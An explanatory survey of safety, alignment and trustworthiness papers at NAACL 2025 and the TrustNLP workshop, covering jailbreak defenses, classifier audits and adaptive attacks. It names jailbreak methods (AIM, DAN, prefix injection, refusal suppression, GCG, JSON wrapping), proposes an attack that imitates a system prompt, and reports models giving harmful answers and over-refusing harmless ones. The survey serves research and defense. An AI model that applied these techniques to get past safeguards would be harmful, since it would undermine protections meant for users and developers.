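# Safety, alignment and trustworthiness research at NAACL 2025 in Albuquerque

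## How papers were selected, and which work on trust won prizes

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) is the main scholarly society for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language. It holds a yearly conference of the same name, and its chapter for the Americas, NAACL, holds another. One of its special interest groups runs a third, Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). Many of the papers at all three conferences are now about large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

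NAACL 2025 met in Albuquerque, New Mexico, from 29 April to 4 May 2025, with a virtual poster day on 6 May. It was the first conference under the chapter's new name, "Nations of the Americas Chapter", which replaced "North American Chapter" and was meant to include all of both continents.

Three terms come up often in the conference's papers on safety. Alignment means training a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Trustworthiness covers truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and explainability. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions presented as part of a role-play.

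Authors first submit their papers to ACL Rolling Review (ARR), a reviewing system that the ACL conferences share. Reviewers write reports, and an area chair summarizes them in a metareview. The authors then decide whether to commit the paper and its reviews to a particular conference. That conference's senior area chairs read the reviews and recommend the paper for the main conference, for Findings (a companion volume for sound papers that the main conference did not take), or for rejection. Main conference and Findings papers both appear in the ACL Anthology, ACL's free online archive.

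### The numbers

According to NAACL's *Proceedings of the Conference* (2025), ARR's October 2024 cycle received 3,185 papers, of which the program chairs estimate that 3,099 were meant for NAACL. The cycle had 10,648 reviewers and 1,432 area chairs. Authors committed 1,647 papers to the conference, including 147 from earlier cycles. The main conference accepted 719 and Findings another 477. The archive's count in *Now available* (Post, 2025) differs slightly, with 638 long papers, 82 short papers and 475 in Findings. It also lists 39 papers from TrustNLP, a workshop on trustworthy language processing.

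NAACL's acceptance rate depends on which papers are counted. The chairs estimate that 22% of the October papers meant for NAACL got into the main conference and 15% into Findings, 37% in all. Of the papers that authors committed, nearly three quarters got into one or the other. About half of the October authors withheld their papers after seeing the reviews, so much of the selection took place before the senior area chairs saw any papers.

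NAACL (2025) set the submission deadline at 15 October 2024, more than six months before the conference. Papers as submitted could not include models released after that date, and the 147 papers from earlier cycles were older still. Authors could add newer models when they revised, but a typical NAACL 2025 experiment tests GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3 or something older. Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores show how models performed in 2024, though the methods may be less dated.

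The conference also had a special theme, "NLP in a Multicultural World", for work on neglected languages and dialects and on cultural bias in models. It drew 71 submissions, and the chairs accepted 23.

### The prizes

NAACL (2025) announced the winners on 24 April. A best-paper committee led by Anna Rumshisky and Marine Carpuat chose most of them without seeing the authors' names. The senior area chairs of each track also judged blind and gave their own awards. The demonstration chairs picked the best demo.

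None of the 25 winning titles concerns jailbreaks or alignment training. The main proceedings included papers on both subjects, so their absence from the winners was the judges' choice. The judges repeatedly rewarded work on measurement: new benchmarks, critiques of benchmarks, and ways of grading what models write. The winners closest to safety are part of this group and deal with how much people rely on a model, whether one model can grade another, and how to tell when a hard test has stopped being hard.

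### Measuring how far people rely on a model

A model is well calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it says "I'm certain" on questions it nearly always gets right and "it could be" on ones it often gets wrong. In *REL-A.I.* (pronounced "rely"), the runner-up for best paper, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2025) argue that calibration is not enough, because a well-chosen phrase does no good if the reader reacts to it in the wrong way. They therefore measured how readers reacted, in nine user studies with 450 participants.

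The preprint *REL-A.I.* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes its method through three experiments, each with 50 people based in the United States. Participants play a trivia game with an AI agent. They see a question, such as one about the capital of Estonia, and then only the opening of the agent's reply ("I'm certain it's..."), without the answer. They either rely on the agent or choose to look the answer up later. Relying on a right answer gains points, relying on a wrong one loses points, and looking it up scores zero. The points do not affect anyone's pay. The reliance rate is the share of times that players choose to rely on the agent.

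The phrases come from earlier work in which the team collected the expressions of confidence that nine public systems, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, used most. They sorted these into expressions of certainty ("undoubtedly it's"), moderate certainty ("I believe it's") and uncertainty ("it could be"). Because people interpret such words very differently, each participant played with more than one agent, and the team compared each person's choices across agents. Afterwards, the players rated each agent's warmth, competence and humanlikeness on five-point scales.

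In one experiment, two agents used identical phrases, except that one opened half its replies with a greeting like "I'm happy to help!" The greetings made that agent seem much warmer (up 33% on average) and somewhat more competent (up 8%). According to the published paper's abstract, people "rely 30% more" on such a model as a result, but in the preprint's data, greetings raised reliance by only 1.68% on average, and the most effective greeting raised it by 2.87%. The 30% is the difference in reliance between groups of participants, sorted by how much more or less competent they found the greeting agent. Participants who thought it more competent relied on it more (a correlation of 0.96), but these opinions were not randomly assigned, so the correlation does not show that they caused the reliance. Politeness is also only one small source of such opinions.

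The experiment on earlier interactions had a more surprising result. Two agents covered the same 30 geography questions, one mixing certain and moderately certain phrases and the other mixing moderately certain and uncertain ones. Zhou and colleagues compared how people treated the moderate phrases that both agents used. Players relied on these phrases 52.4% of the time when they came from the confident agent and 57.4% when they came from the hesitant one. (The preprint's running text gives 49% and 54%, which is also a five-point gap.) For "I'm pretty sure it's..." the difference reached 20%. Yet the same players rated the hesitant agent as less competent, at 2.45 out of 5 against 3.35, and only 39.8% wanted to play with it again, against 74% for the confident one.

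People who had a low opinion of an agent still trusted its more confident statements. Listeners took into account that "pretty sure" was the most confident phrase one agent used and the least confident the other used. This is the paper's best evidence for its main claim. Calibration research usually scores each statement separately, so two models could both pass such a check even if people act differently on the same sentence from each.

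The last experiment varied the subject, with questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The figures are reliance rates in percent.

| Agent's phrase | College maths | Abstract algebra | Philosophy | World religion | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 90.1 | 87.0 | 89.1 | 83.9 | 83.3 |
| Moderately certain | 58.5 | 59.8 | 52.7 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Uncertain | 14.6 | 12.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |

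People relied more on the agent for questions involving calculation, most clearly when it expressed uncertainty. They relied on its uncertain answers about twice as much in mathematics as in law. Zhou and colleagues suspect that people still think of computers as calculating machines, but they did not test this explanation.

The design hides the answer to isolate the effect of the wording, but this also removes what a real user would check first. Someone who half remembers that the capital of Estonia is Tallinn will treat "I think it's Tallinn" differently from "I think it's Riga". The games were also in English, with short factual answers and no follow-up questions. Extra reliance on an agent is good when the agent is right, so a developer using this method before a release would need to compare the reliance rates with the model's accuracy to judge harm.

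### Models as graders of other models

A model's output is harder to grade when it is a paragraph than when it is a choice among four options. By 2024 many researchers had another model do the grading, usually by asking it to score a broad quality such as helpfulness or harmlessness. *The BIGGEN BENCH* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2025), which won the conference's best paper award, replaces those broad labels with separate criteria for each test item.

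The benchmark covers nine capabilities: instruction following, grounding (sticking to the material in the prompt), planning, reasoning, refinement, safety, theory of mind, tool use and multilingual ability. These are divided into 77 tasks and 765 items. Each item has an input, a reference answer and a rubric that describes what a response must do to earn each score from 1 to 5. For one mathematics problem, the grader checks whether the solution substitutes the variables repeatedly to reduce the number 560.

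People wrote half of the items. The first author designed the tasks and refined them in discussion with the item writers, who were eighteen of the co-authors and, for the multilingual part, ten native speakers. After cuts, 385 items remained. GPT-4 then generated new items modeled on these, and for each the team kept the candidate least similar to the existing items. The co-authors checked one another's sections and removed five items that two reviewers both found faulty.

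Kim and colleagues ran 103 models through the benchmark and used five models as judges, because a model that grades tends to prefer its own responses. To check the judges, they had people grade 3,236 of the responses and computed the correlation between human and machine scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The best single judge, the April 2024 version of GPT-4-Turbo, averaged 0.623. A majority vote of all five judges reached only 0.627, with five times as much grading. An open model that the team trained to grade using GPT-4's feedback reached 0.577, about level with Claude 3 Opus, and 0.607 when it graded several times and pooled the results.

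A correlation of 0.623 means that the judge's scores account for about 39% (0.623 squared) of the variation in the human scores. That is enough to compare models over hundreds of items, but not to trust the grade on any one item. The same judge's agreement with humans also varied a lot by subject, from 0.718 on grounding and 0.692 on safety to 0.551 on tool use and 0.478 on theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and feel. Kim and colleagues recommend that users read at least a sample of the verbal feedback themselves.

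The item-by-item rubrics do seem worth the effort. The same judges agreed less with people when given broad criteria instead, and the small open judge with specific rubrics agreed with people more than GPT-4-Turbo did with broad ones. Oddly, criteria written for a whole domain, which fell between the two in detail, did worse than the broadest kind. The main judge also didn't simply favor longer responses, a known weakness of model graders. Across 78,795 judgments, the correlation between length and score was 0.05.

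Safety takes up eight of the tasks and 80 items. They cover quite different things:

- explaining what is controversial in a text
- admitting ignorance about obscure facts
- refusing to write code that makes decisions by race, religion or gender
- keeping a secret that a user has confided
- mentioning possible harms when giving a list or advice
- acting as if it had forgotten a concept that the prompt rules out
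- avoiding toxic content
- responding to moral dilemmas, a task that the team leaves out of the averages because the answers are subjective

In a typical item, a user wants to learn to invest in stocks for the long term, and the rubric gives credit for covering the risks, the ethics and ways to limit losses. This notion of safety is broader than refusing dangerous requests, and some readers would call part of it good manners rather than safety. With ten items per task, the benchmark can roughly measure a model's overall safety but gives little information about its handling of secrets or its honesty separately.

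The gap between proprietary and open models was smaller on safety than on any other capability, with an effect size of 0.36, compared with 0.84 for multilingual ability. Among the 61 open models with chat training, size explained only 13% of the variation in safety scores, compared with 31% for tool use. This fits the authors' view that the quality of the training after the initial phase matters a great deal.

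### When a hard test stops being hard

*Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (Sung, Gor and colleagues, 2024), one of ten outstanding papers, deals with datasets that researchers built to be hard for models but manageable for people. These datasets lose their value as models improve, so it helps to know when that has happened. Their questions are mostly trivia, and "adversarial" here does not refer to jailbreaks.

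Comparing the percentage of right answers is a poor way to find such questions, because a badly written one can look hard. "What is a capital of Georgia?" trips up experts and beginners alike, since both Atlanta and Tbilisi will do. The paper's metric, AdvScore, borrows a remedy from educational testing. In item response theory, every person or model has a skill $\beta$, and every question has a difficulty $\theta$ and a discriminability $\gamma$. The probability of a right answer is

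$$p = \sigma(\gamma(\beta - \theta)),$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. If skill equals difficulty, the odds are even. On a good question ($\gamma$ well above zero) the odds rise quickly with skill, while on the Georgia question they barely move.

The score for a question is then

$$\text{AdvScore} = \frac{\mu}{1+\delta}\,(1+\kappa).$$

Here the margin $\mu$ is the probability that a human player of above-average skill gets the question right, minus the same probability for an above-average model. $\delta$ measures how much the top human players' chances of answering correctly differ, which Sung and colleagues treat as a sign of ambiguity, and $\kappa$ is a bonus between 0 and 1 for questions that separate skilled players from unskilled ones. A negative score means that the question is easier for models than for people.

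The score depends mostly on the margin. Since $\delta$ is an average deviation between probabilities, it cannot exceed 0.5, so even total disagreement among experts lowers the score by at most a third. In the four datasets that the team compared, $\delta$ averaged between 0.01 and 0.11.

Two of those four were easier for models than for people. Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, scored −0.21, and the fact-checking set FM2 scored −0.07. Both had been below zero since 2022, according to the paper. TrickMe was the most adversarial set against the models of 2020, but its score then fell sharply, to 0.13. AdvQA, a set of 182 questions that the team had built, had the highest score, 0.31. Its writers could see models' answers while typing and reword a question until the models failed. The answer to one question was the president of the country that the second letter of "BRICS" stands for;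 the human players answered Putin and GPT-4 answered Russia.

AdvQA's win calls for some caution because the same team created the dataset and the metric, and particularly because it gave prizes to the writers with the highest scores. The decline of the older datasets is the more useful finding, and it does not depend on AdvQA. The main obstacle to wider use is that the method needs answers from many people, including skilled ones, for every dataset.

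### Other prizes related to trust

The senior area chairs for interpretability, the study of why a model produces the output it does, gave their award to Nitay Calderon and Roi Reichart for "On Behalf of the Stakeholders", a paper on trends in interpretability research since the arrival of large language models. Another of the outstanding papers, Multi3Hate by Minh Duc Bui, Katharina von der Wense and Anne Lauscher, concerns detecting hate speech in images and text across languages and cultures. The summarization track's award went to Haoyuan Li and colleagues for "Coverage-based Fairness in Multi-document Summarization", on fairness in summaries that draw on several documents.

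## Safety and alignment papers at the main conference

Judging by their titles, papers on safety were a small part of the main conference. Ten long papers have "safe", "safety", "safer" or "safeguard" in their titles, and six others have "jailbreak". One short paper has "safety" in its title. That makes 17 of about 720 papers, or 2.4%. The true share is higher, because this count misses papers on red teaming, prompt injection and the instruction hierarchy, as well as about ten whose titles mention hallucination (fluent output that is false or unsupported).

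Five of the six papers with "jailbreak" in their titles present attacks, and broadly they show that safety training and existing defenses still left models open to misuse. The six papers below instead present three defenses, two studies of what training does to a model, and an audit of the classifiers that screen content.

### Training a model to put the system prompt first

A chatbot's developer usually writes a system prompt with general rules, and the user writes the rest of the input. In many jailbreaks, the user's text contradicts the system prompt, for instance by telling the model to play a character who has no rules. In *Goal-Conditioned DPO*, Maeng, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models to follow the system prompt when the two conflict.

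Their method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Older methods first train a separate reward model to predict people's preferences and then train the chatbot to score well on it. DPO skips the reward model. For each prompt $x$ it takes a preferred answer $y_w$ and a less preferred answer $y_l$, and adjusts the model to minimize

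$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model being trained gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ is the probability under a copy frozen before training. Each fraction measures how much more or less likely an answer has become. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the training examples, and $\sigma$ is again an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1.

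At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the other one. The constant $\beta$ determines how much the model has to change before the loss becomes small. Maeng and colleagues tried values from 0.012 to 0.018 on one of their models. At 0.015, doubling the probability of the preferred answer and halving that of the other lowers the loss only to 0.683, so training still favors much larger changes.

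If the preferred answer to every harmful request in plain DPO training is a refusal, the model can learn to refuse regardless of the system prompt. It may also start refusing requests it should answer.

Goal-conditioned DPO splits the prompt $x$ into a system prompt $g$ and a user prompt $u$, and uses every pair of answers twice. Under a system prompt that describes a "good bot", the refusal is the preferred answer. Under one that describes a "bad bot", the harmful answer is preferred. The user's request stays exactly the same. The loss becomes

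$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GC-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{w,g}|g,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{w,g}|g,u)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{l,g}|g,u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{l,g}|g,u)}\right)\right],$$

where the extra subscript $g$ means that the system prompt decides which answer counts as the better one. The formula is otherwise the same as before, and the real change is in the data. Since only the system prompt differs between the two versions of an example, the model has to read it to get both right. After training, the developer always uses the good-bot prompt.

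Zhang, Yang and colleagues had already trained models on opposite goals in *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (2023), using ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example answers). They gave the same reason: a model that only sees "put safety first" may ignore the instruction, because every example contains it.

Maeng and colleagues trained their model on only 600 requests. Of these, 400 were harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard set. For each one, they collected a refusal and a harmful answer from the model itself, using a jailbreak to get the harmful answer. The other 200 were ordinary requests, included to keep the model useful. Training took under four hours on one GPU. They tested the model on 120 other AdvBench requests, using GPT-4o-mini to judge whether the answers were harmful.

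The main test used Vicuna-7B, an open model with little safety training. The table shows the attack success rate, which is the percentage of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

| Attack | No defense | Goal prioritization | Plain DPO | Goal-conditioned DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 20.0 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| AIM (role-play) | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 21.7 |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 49.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.7 |
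| Prefix injection | 88.3 | 99.2 | 78.3 | 4.2 |
| Refusal suppression | 53.3 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| GCG (computed suffix) | 95.0 | 0.8 | 6.7 | 0.8 |
| Average | 67.1 | 17.5 | 14.6 | 5.0 |

The main result is that the average, which includes requests with no attack, fell from 67.1% to 5.0%. Over the five attacks alone, it fell from 76.5% to 5.8%.

The advantage over plain DPO comes almost entirely from prefix injection, where the user tells the model to start its answer with an agreeable phrase. Without that row, plain DPO would average 1.8% and goal-conditioned DPO 5.2%. Stopping prefix injection matters because the attack is simple and well known, but an average over six rows depends heavily on which attacks the team picked. It's odd that AIM remains the most successful attack, since the paper gives it as the example of a jailbreak for producing the harmful training answers.

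The case for goal conditioning is stronger on Llama2-7B-chat, which already had safety training. Plain DPO reduced the average attack success rate from 11.8% to 1.3%, and the goal-conditioned version reduced it to 1.7%. But plain DPO also made the model refuse most instructions, including harmless ones, so its score on MT-Bench, which grades conversations from 1 to 10, dropped from 5.62 to 1.23. The goal-conditioned model scored 6.08. On Vicuna-7B, the original model scored 5.91, the goal-conditioned model 5.68, and the plain DPO model 4.70.

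Maeng and colleagues noticed that scores on two of their three usefulness tests, those for trivia and common sense, hardly changed even when a model had stopped following instructions. A defense paper that reports only such tests could miss this damage.

The method's main weakness is that whoever controls the system prompt can switch the protection off, because the training teaches the model to give harmful answers when the system prompt asks for a bad bot. Maeng and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with access to the system prompt could undermine the defense. This may be an acceptable risk for a company that runs its own chatbot. The method seems a poor fit for open models like the two in the experiments, because anyone who downloads such a model can write its system prompt.

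Later work also criticized plain DPO as a method of safety training. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues analyze the gradients of the DPO loss, argue that it is poorly suited to teaching refusals, and train refusal as a separate objective. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives two examples of DPO failing. In one, a DPO-trained Vicuna-7B was asked how to find an ex-boyfriend's Facebook login and explained how to reset his password. In the other, a jailbreak presented as a movie plot succeeded. Both examples were hand-picked for a paper that proposes a rival method, so they illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

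### Recognizing harmful prompts from gradients

Another approach is to block harmful prompts before the model answers, without changing the model. *SafeQuant* (Padakandla, Babar and colleagues, 2025) does this with a detector that examines the model's internals for signs that a prompt is harmful.

SafeQuant relies on gradients, which training programs use to determine how much, and in which direction, to change each of a model's parameters to make some output more likely. It calculates the gradients that would make the model begin its answer with "Sure", but never applies the changes. "Sure" is a natural way to begin answering a harmless prompt. If the prompt is harmful, that opening conflicts with the model's safety training, and the pattern of gradients looks different.

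The detector then works as follows:

1. It collects the gradients from the last five of the model's processing blocks.
2. For each artificial neuron, it marks the 200 connections with the largest gradients as 1 and everything else as 0. This keeps their positions and throws away their sizes.
3. It cuts the resulting grid into 16 strips and summarizes each strip by 20 typical patterns, using a standard clustering method.
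4. A conventional classifier (a support vector machine), trained on labeled prompts, decides whether the summary looks safe or harmful.

The team compared this with two earlier detectors that also use gradients. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares a prompt's gradients with those of a few reference prompts, and Gradient Cuff measures how the model's tendency to refuse shifts under small changes to the prompt. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that are flagged. A perfect detector scores 1.

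| Dataset | Model | SafeQuant | SafeQuant, random connections | GradSafe | Gradient Cuff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | Llama2-7B | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.71 | – |
| XSTest | Llama2-7B | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 | – |
| WildJailbreak | Llama3-8B | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| WordGame | Llama3-8B | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

The largest gain, which the paper's abstract reports, is 57 points over GradSafe on WordGame, where prompts hide harmful words behind harmless substitutes. The comparison somewhat favors SafeQuant, which was trained on 80% of the WordGame prompts and tested on the rest, whereas GradSafe had only its few reference prompts, none of them from WordGame. Padakandla and colleagues also chose the detector's settings on WordGame, and accuracy fell from 87% to 73% when they used 40 typical patterns per strip instead of 20.

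The column for random connections gives results for a variant that picks the connections at random and keeps the sizes of their gradients. On WildJailbreak it did practically as well as the full method, and with only about 200 test prompts, a difference of 0.01 is not meaningful. The careful selection in step 2 clearly helps on the other datasets, but much of the lead over the older detectors probably comes from training on similar prompts.

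SafeQuant did worse than GradSafe on XSTest, which tests for excessive caution with harmless questions that sound dangerous. One in five of the prompts SafeQuant flagged there was harmless. These false alarms bear on the claim that the detector keeps the model useful. The evidence for that claim is Llama3-8B's score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, which was 54.1% with or without SafeQuant. But MMLU questions rarely sound dangerous, so they are an easy test of false alarms.

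To see whether the detector would generalize, the team left out one category of harm at a time, such as malware or hate, trained it on the other five, and tested it on the missing one. Accuracy ranged from 86% to 97%. Only the topic was new in these tests, since every prompt still used the WordGame format, though the paper calls them unseen attacks. A similar test on persuasive prompts gave 95% to 98%. Neither test shows that the detector would catch a new type of disguise.

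The method needs access to a model's parameters, so the companies that run GPT-4 and Claude could use it on those models, but outsiders cannot. It also depends on the model's existing safety training, which creates the conflict with "Sure", so it would presumably detect little in a model without that training.

### Unlearning the agreeable opening

The third defense starts from the same observation about how harmful answers begin. *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch* (Ouyang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) presents Layer-AdvPatcher, which changes only some of a model's layers, the successive stages that process text. The method first finds the layers that most favor agreeable words such as "Sure" in response to harmful requests. It then pushes these layers to produce varied harmful answers and trains the model to unlearn them. Because the model itself generates the harmful examples, they reflect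 its own weak points rather than those covered by an outside list.

The team tested two models and reported fewer successful jailbreaks with little loss of usefulness on harmless requests. The method makes an agreeable opening less likely, which helps if the rest of the harmful answer depends on that opening. It should help less against jailbreaks that get the model to produce harmful content after a neutral opening or in the middle of a story.

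### How deep alignment goes

A defense can work by changing the first few words of an answer, which raises the question of how much of alignment is similarly superficial. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) address this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*. They call a change superficial if it only restyles the model's choice of words and doesn't alter its grasp of how the parts of a text relate to each other.

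To isolate such changes, they take a model that has not yet had alignment training and adjust only its last step, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of the next word. They then compare it with the fully aligned model. They count whatever the adjusted model can match as superficial and attribute the remaining gap to deeper changes.

The superficial part was large for safety and for avoiding toxic language, but smaller for tasks that require reasoning or an understanding of context. The team could also move the superficial part from one model to another, and use it to restore a model whose alignment had been damaged. These techniques are useful, but they also suggest why safety training is fragile, since a behavior that sits in the last step is easy to add and probably easy to remove. The split depends on how "superficial" is defined. Here it refers to a change made at the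 last step, which can do more than swap polite words for rude ones and may still be important.

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied how fine-tuning affects a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Fine-tuning examples often include questions about things the model never learned in its initial training. The model can't learn to answer these from knowledge, so it learns what kind of answer people expect and gives the same kind when a user later asks about something unfamiliar. It invents confident details if the examples had confident, detailed answers, and is more likely to admit ignorance if they had "I don't know".

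The team confirmed this in controlled experiments on TriviaQA and MMLU, using both ordinary fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then applied the finding to longer texts, namely biographies and the plots of books and films. On these texts, the reward model, which scores answers during training, can hallucinate and reward false statements. Controlling how the reward model behaves on unfamiliar material helped training reduce errors more effectively.

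This gives developers a fairly concrete task, relabeling the unfamiliar examples. Finding these examples is the hard part because they differ from model to model, and a dataset that suits one model may train another to guess.

### Auditing the safety classifiers

Many companies rely on safety classifiers, separate models that label text as harmful or harmless. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) audited four commercial ones: OpenAI's moderation service, Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation and Clarifai.

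Achara and Chhabra tested fairness in two ways. Demographic parity holds when a classifier flags text connected with different groups equally often. This measure can mislead on its own because the texts from one group may contain more harmful material, so they also used conditional statistical parity, which compares only texts that are alike in some relevant respect. To test robustness, they made small, natural changes to the wording and checked whether the label stayed the same.

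An audit of four closed classifier services found gaps in both fairness and robustness. Either problem carries over to any product that uses the classifier as a filter and to research that uses it as a judge. Because the services are closed, an outside audit can show that a classifier treats similar texts differently but not why, and the companies can change the services at any time.

### Attackers who adapt

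A defense can do well against known attacks and still fail once attackers know how it works. Security researchers therefore ask for adaptive tests, in which the attacker studies the defense and designs an attack against it.

Goal-conditioned DPO was not tested this way. AIM, DAN, prefix injection and refusal suppression are fixed texts written before the defense existed. GCG computes a string of characters from a model's gradients and could be rerun against the defended model, but Maeng and colleagues describe no attack that exploits the new training. An obvious one would be a user prompt that imitates the bad-bot system prompt, since the model was trained to comply when given that prompt.

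Padakandla and colleagues went somewhat further, testing three attacks that generate prompts automatically: GCG, PAIR and AutoDAN. On the WordGame data, these always succeeded against the unprotected Llama3-8B, but at most 5.9% of the time when SafeQuant was added. The paper describes no attacks designed to fool the detector as well as the chatbot. An attacker with the model's parameters could search for harmful prompts whose gradients look harmless. *GradSafe* acknowledges that publishing its detector could lead to such adaptive attacks.

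Retests of other defenses suggest that this matters a great deal. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that they had tailored attacks to each of twelve recent defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, and got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Most of the twelve had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. The three NAACL defenses were not among those tested.

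## The TrustNLP workshop of 3 May 2025

TrustNLP is a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference but with its own organizers, reviewers and proceedings. It has met every year since 2021 alongside one of the ACL conferences. The fifth edition took place in Albuquerque on 3 May 2025, the day before NAACL ended.

In August 2026 the organizers published a survey of the workshop's history, *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). According to the survey, the proceedings had 8 papers in each of the first two years, when most of the work concerned bias or explaining models' decisions. The number rose to 28 in 2023, at the first workshop after ChatGPT's release, and to 38 in 2025.

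Six of the twelve program chairs for 2025 listed an affiliation with Amazon, which sponsored the workshop with the bank Capital One. The three keynote speakers were Mor Geva of Tel Aviv University and Google, who studies the inner workings of language models; Eric Wallace of OpenAI, who works on security and privacy; and Niloofar Mireshghallah, then at the University of Washington, who specializes in privacy. The workshop's website, *Fifth Workshop on Trustworthy Natural Language Processing* (TrustNLP, 2025), lists no titles for their talks and no prize-winning paper.

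The workshop accepted 45 of 66 submissions (68%), according to the introduction to its proceedings, *The 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (TrustNLP, 2025). NAACL's main conference and Findings together accepted 37%. The workshop also had a fast track for papers already reviewed at ARR or an ACL conference with an average rating above 2.5, which gave papers that a main conference had not accepted another chance.

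The proceedings contain 38 of the 45 papers, because authors could present a paper without publishing it there. The introduction gives the number published as 37, but the table of contents lists 38. The Anthology's record, *Proceedings of the 5th Workshop on Trustworthy NLP* (TrustNLP, 2025), also lists 38 papers, plus an entry for the volume itself.

### Getting a model to rewrite its harmful answers

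The main-conference defenses either retrained a model or trained a detector on its internals. Kim and Cho (2025), in *Break the Breakout*, wanted something that a company could add at once to an open model with no safety training. They have the model criticize and rewrite its own answers:

1. The model answers the user's prompt as usual.
2. A "cost model", which other researchers had trained to score how harmful a text is, checks the answer. Harmless answers need no further work.
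3. If the answer is harmful, the model writes feedback on it. The instructions tell the model that the answer contains harmful content and force the feedback to begin "The problem with this response is that". Without this push, a model with no safety training may approve any answer that does what the user asked.
4. The model rewrites the answer in light of the feedback, and the cost model checks the new version. The loop repeats until an answer passes or the system reaches a limit.

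Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024) tested this on 619 jailbreak prompts in the preprint of the same name and generated 2,623 answers per model. The table shows attack success rates in percent for two open models without dedicated safety training.

| Defense | Starling-7B | Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.1 | 79.7 |
| In-context defense (examples in the prompt) | 55.0 | 63.3 |
| Self-Reminder (a reminder to be safe) | 48.8 | 64.4 |
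| SmoothLLM (a vote over altered prompts) | 47.9 | 48.7 |
| Self-refinement, one round | 2.0 | 5.3 |

For comparison, Llama-2-7B-chat, which did have safety training, scored 11.9% with no added defense.

These results overstate how well self-refinement works, because the cost model that decides which answers to rewrite also decides whether the attack succeeded. If it misses a harmful answer, that answer goes through unchanged and counts as safe. The other defenses had no access to this model. A system that replaced every flagged answer with "I can't help with that" would presumably score close to 0% on the same measure, so rewriting is only worthwhile if the new answers are more useful than a stock refusal. The team argues that they are, and 54.6% of Starling's final answers contained none of the usual refusal phrases.

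Most of the defense's failures happened during the rewriting, even when the feedback was correct. The model had to reread the original jailbreak to fix its answer, and it followed the jailbreak again. To prevent this, the team wrapped the prompt and the harmful answer in JSON, a format for storing data, so that the model would treat them as material to edit. Attackers use the same trick to hide harmful requests inside coding or translation tasks. With this formatting, the defense needed fewer rounds to do about as well as the plain version did in four. It never reduced failures to zero, and it does not work for every model.

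### Whether small models can correct themselves

Kim and Cho's method assumes that a 7-billion-parameter model can improve an answer when told what is wrong with it. Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023) gave reason to doubt this in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*. They found that models could avoid biased or discriminatory answers when instructed to, but only if they had at least about 22 billion parameters.

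Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, put the threshold for moral self-correction at 3.8 billion parameters. They tested seven models, from 355 million to 70 billion parameters, on two benchmarks. In Winogender, the model supplies a pronoun in a sentence about someone's occupation, and an answer counts as fair if it begins with "they", "their" or "them". In BBQ, the model answers questions that the text leaves open, so the only right answer is that nobody can tell. They compared each model's answers with and without an added instruction to avoid stereotypes.

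Every model from 3.8 billion parameters up improved with the instruction. The 1-billion-parameter model got worse, and the two smallest couldn't keep to the answer format. More specific instructions helped more. When told to use "they", every model from 3.8 billion parameters up scored perfectly, but this measures how well they follow instructions rather than whether they understand fairness. Asking a model to reason first about how to avoid bias helped consistently only at 70 billion parameters.

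There is little evidence for the threshold. The team tested no models between 1 and 3.8 billion parameters. The only 3.8-billion model was Phi-3, and all the larger ones were from the older Llama-2 family. Phi-3 did better on BBQ than every Llama-2 model, including the one with 70 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. Liu and colleagues credit Phi-3's safety training, which is plausible, but the two families differ in many other ways.

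The team also gave the models the opposite instruction, to make sure their answers were biased. The 7-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2 became less fair on every task, while Phi-3 and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 became less fair on only some. A model that follows corrective instructions well may follow harmful ones just as well, which is the same weakness that spoiled Kim and Cho's rewrites.

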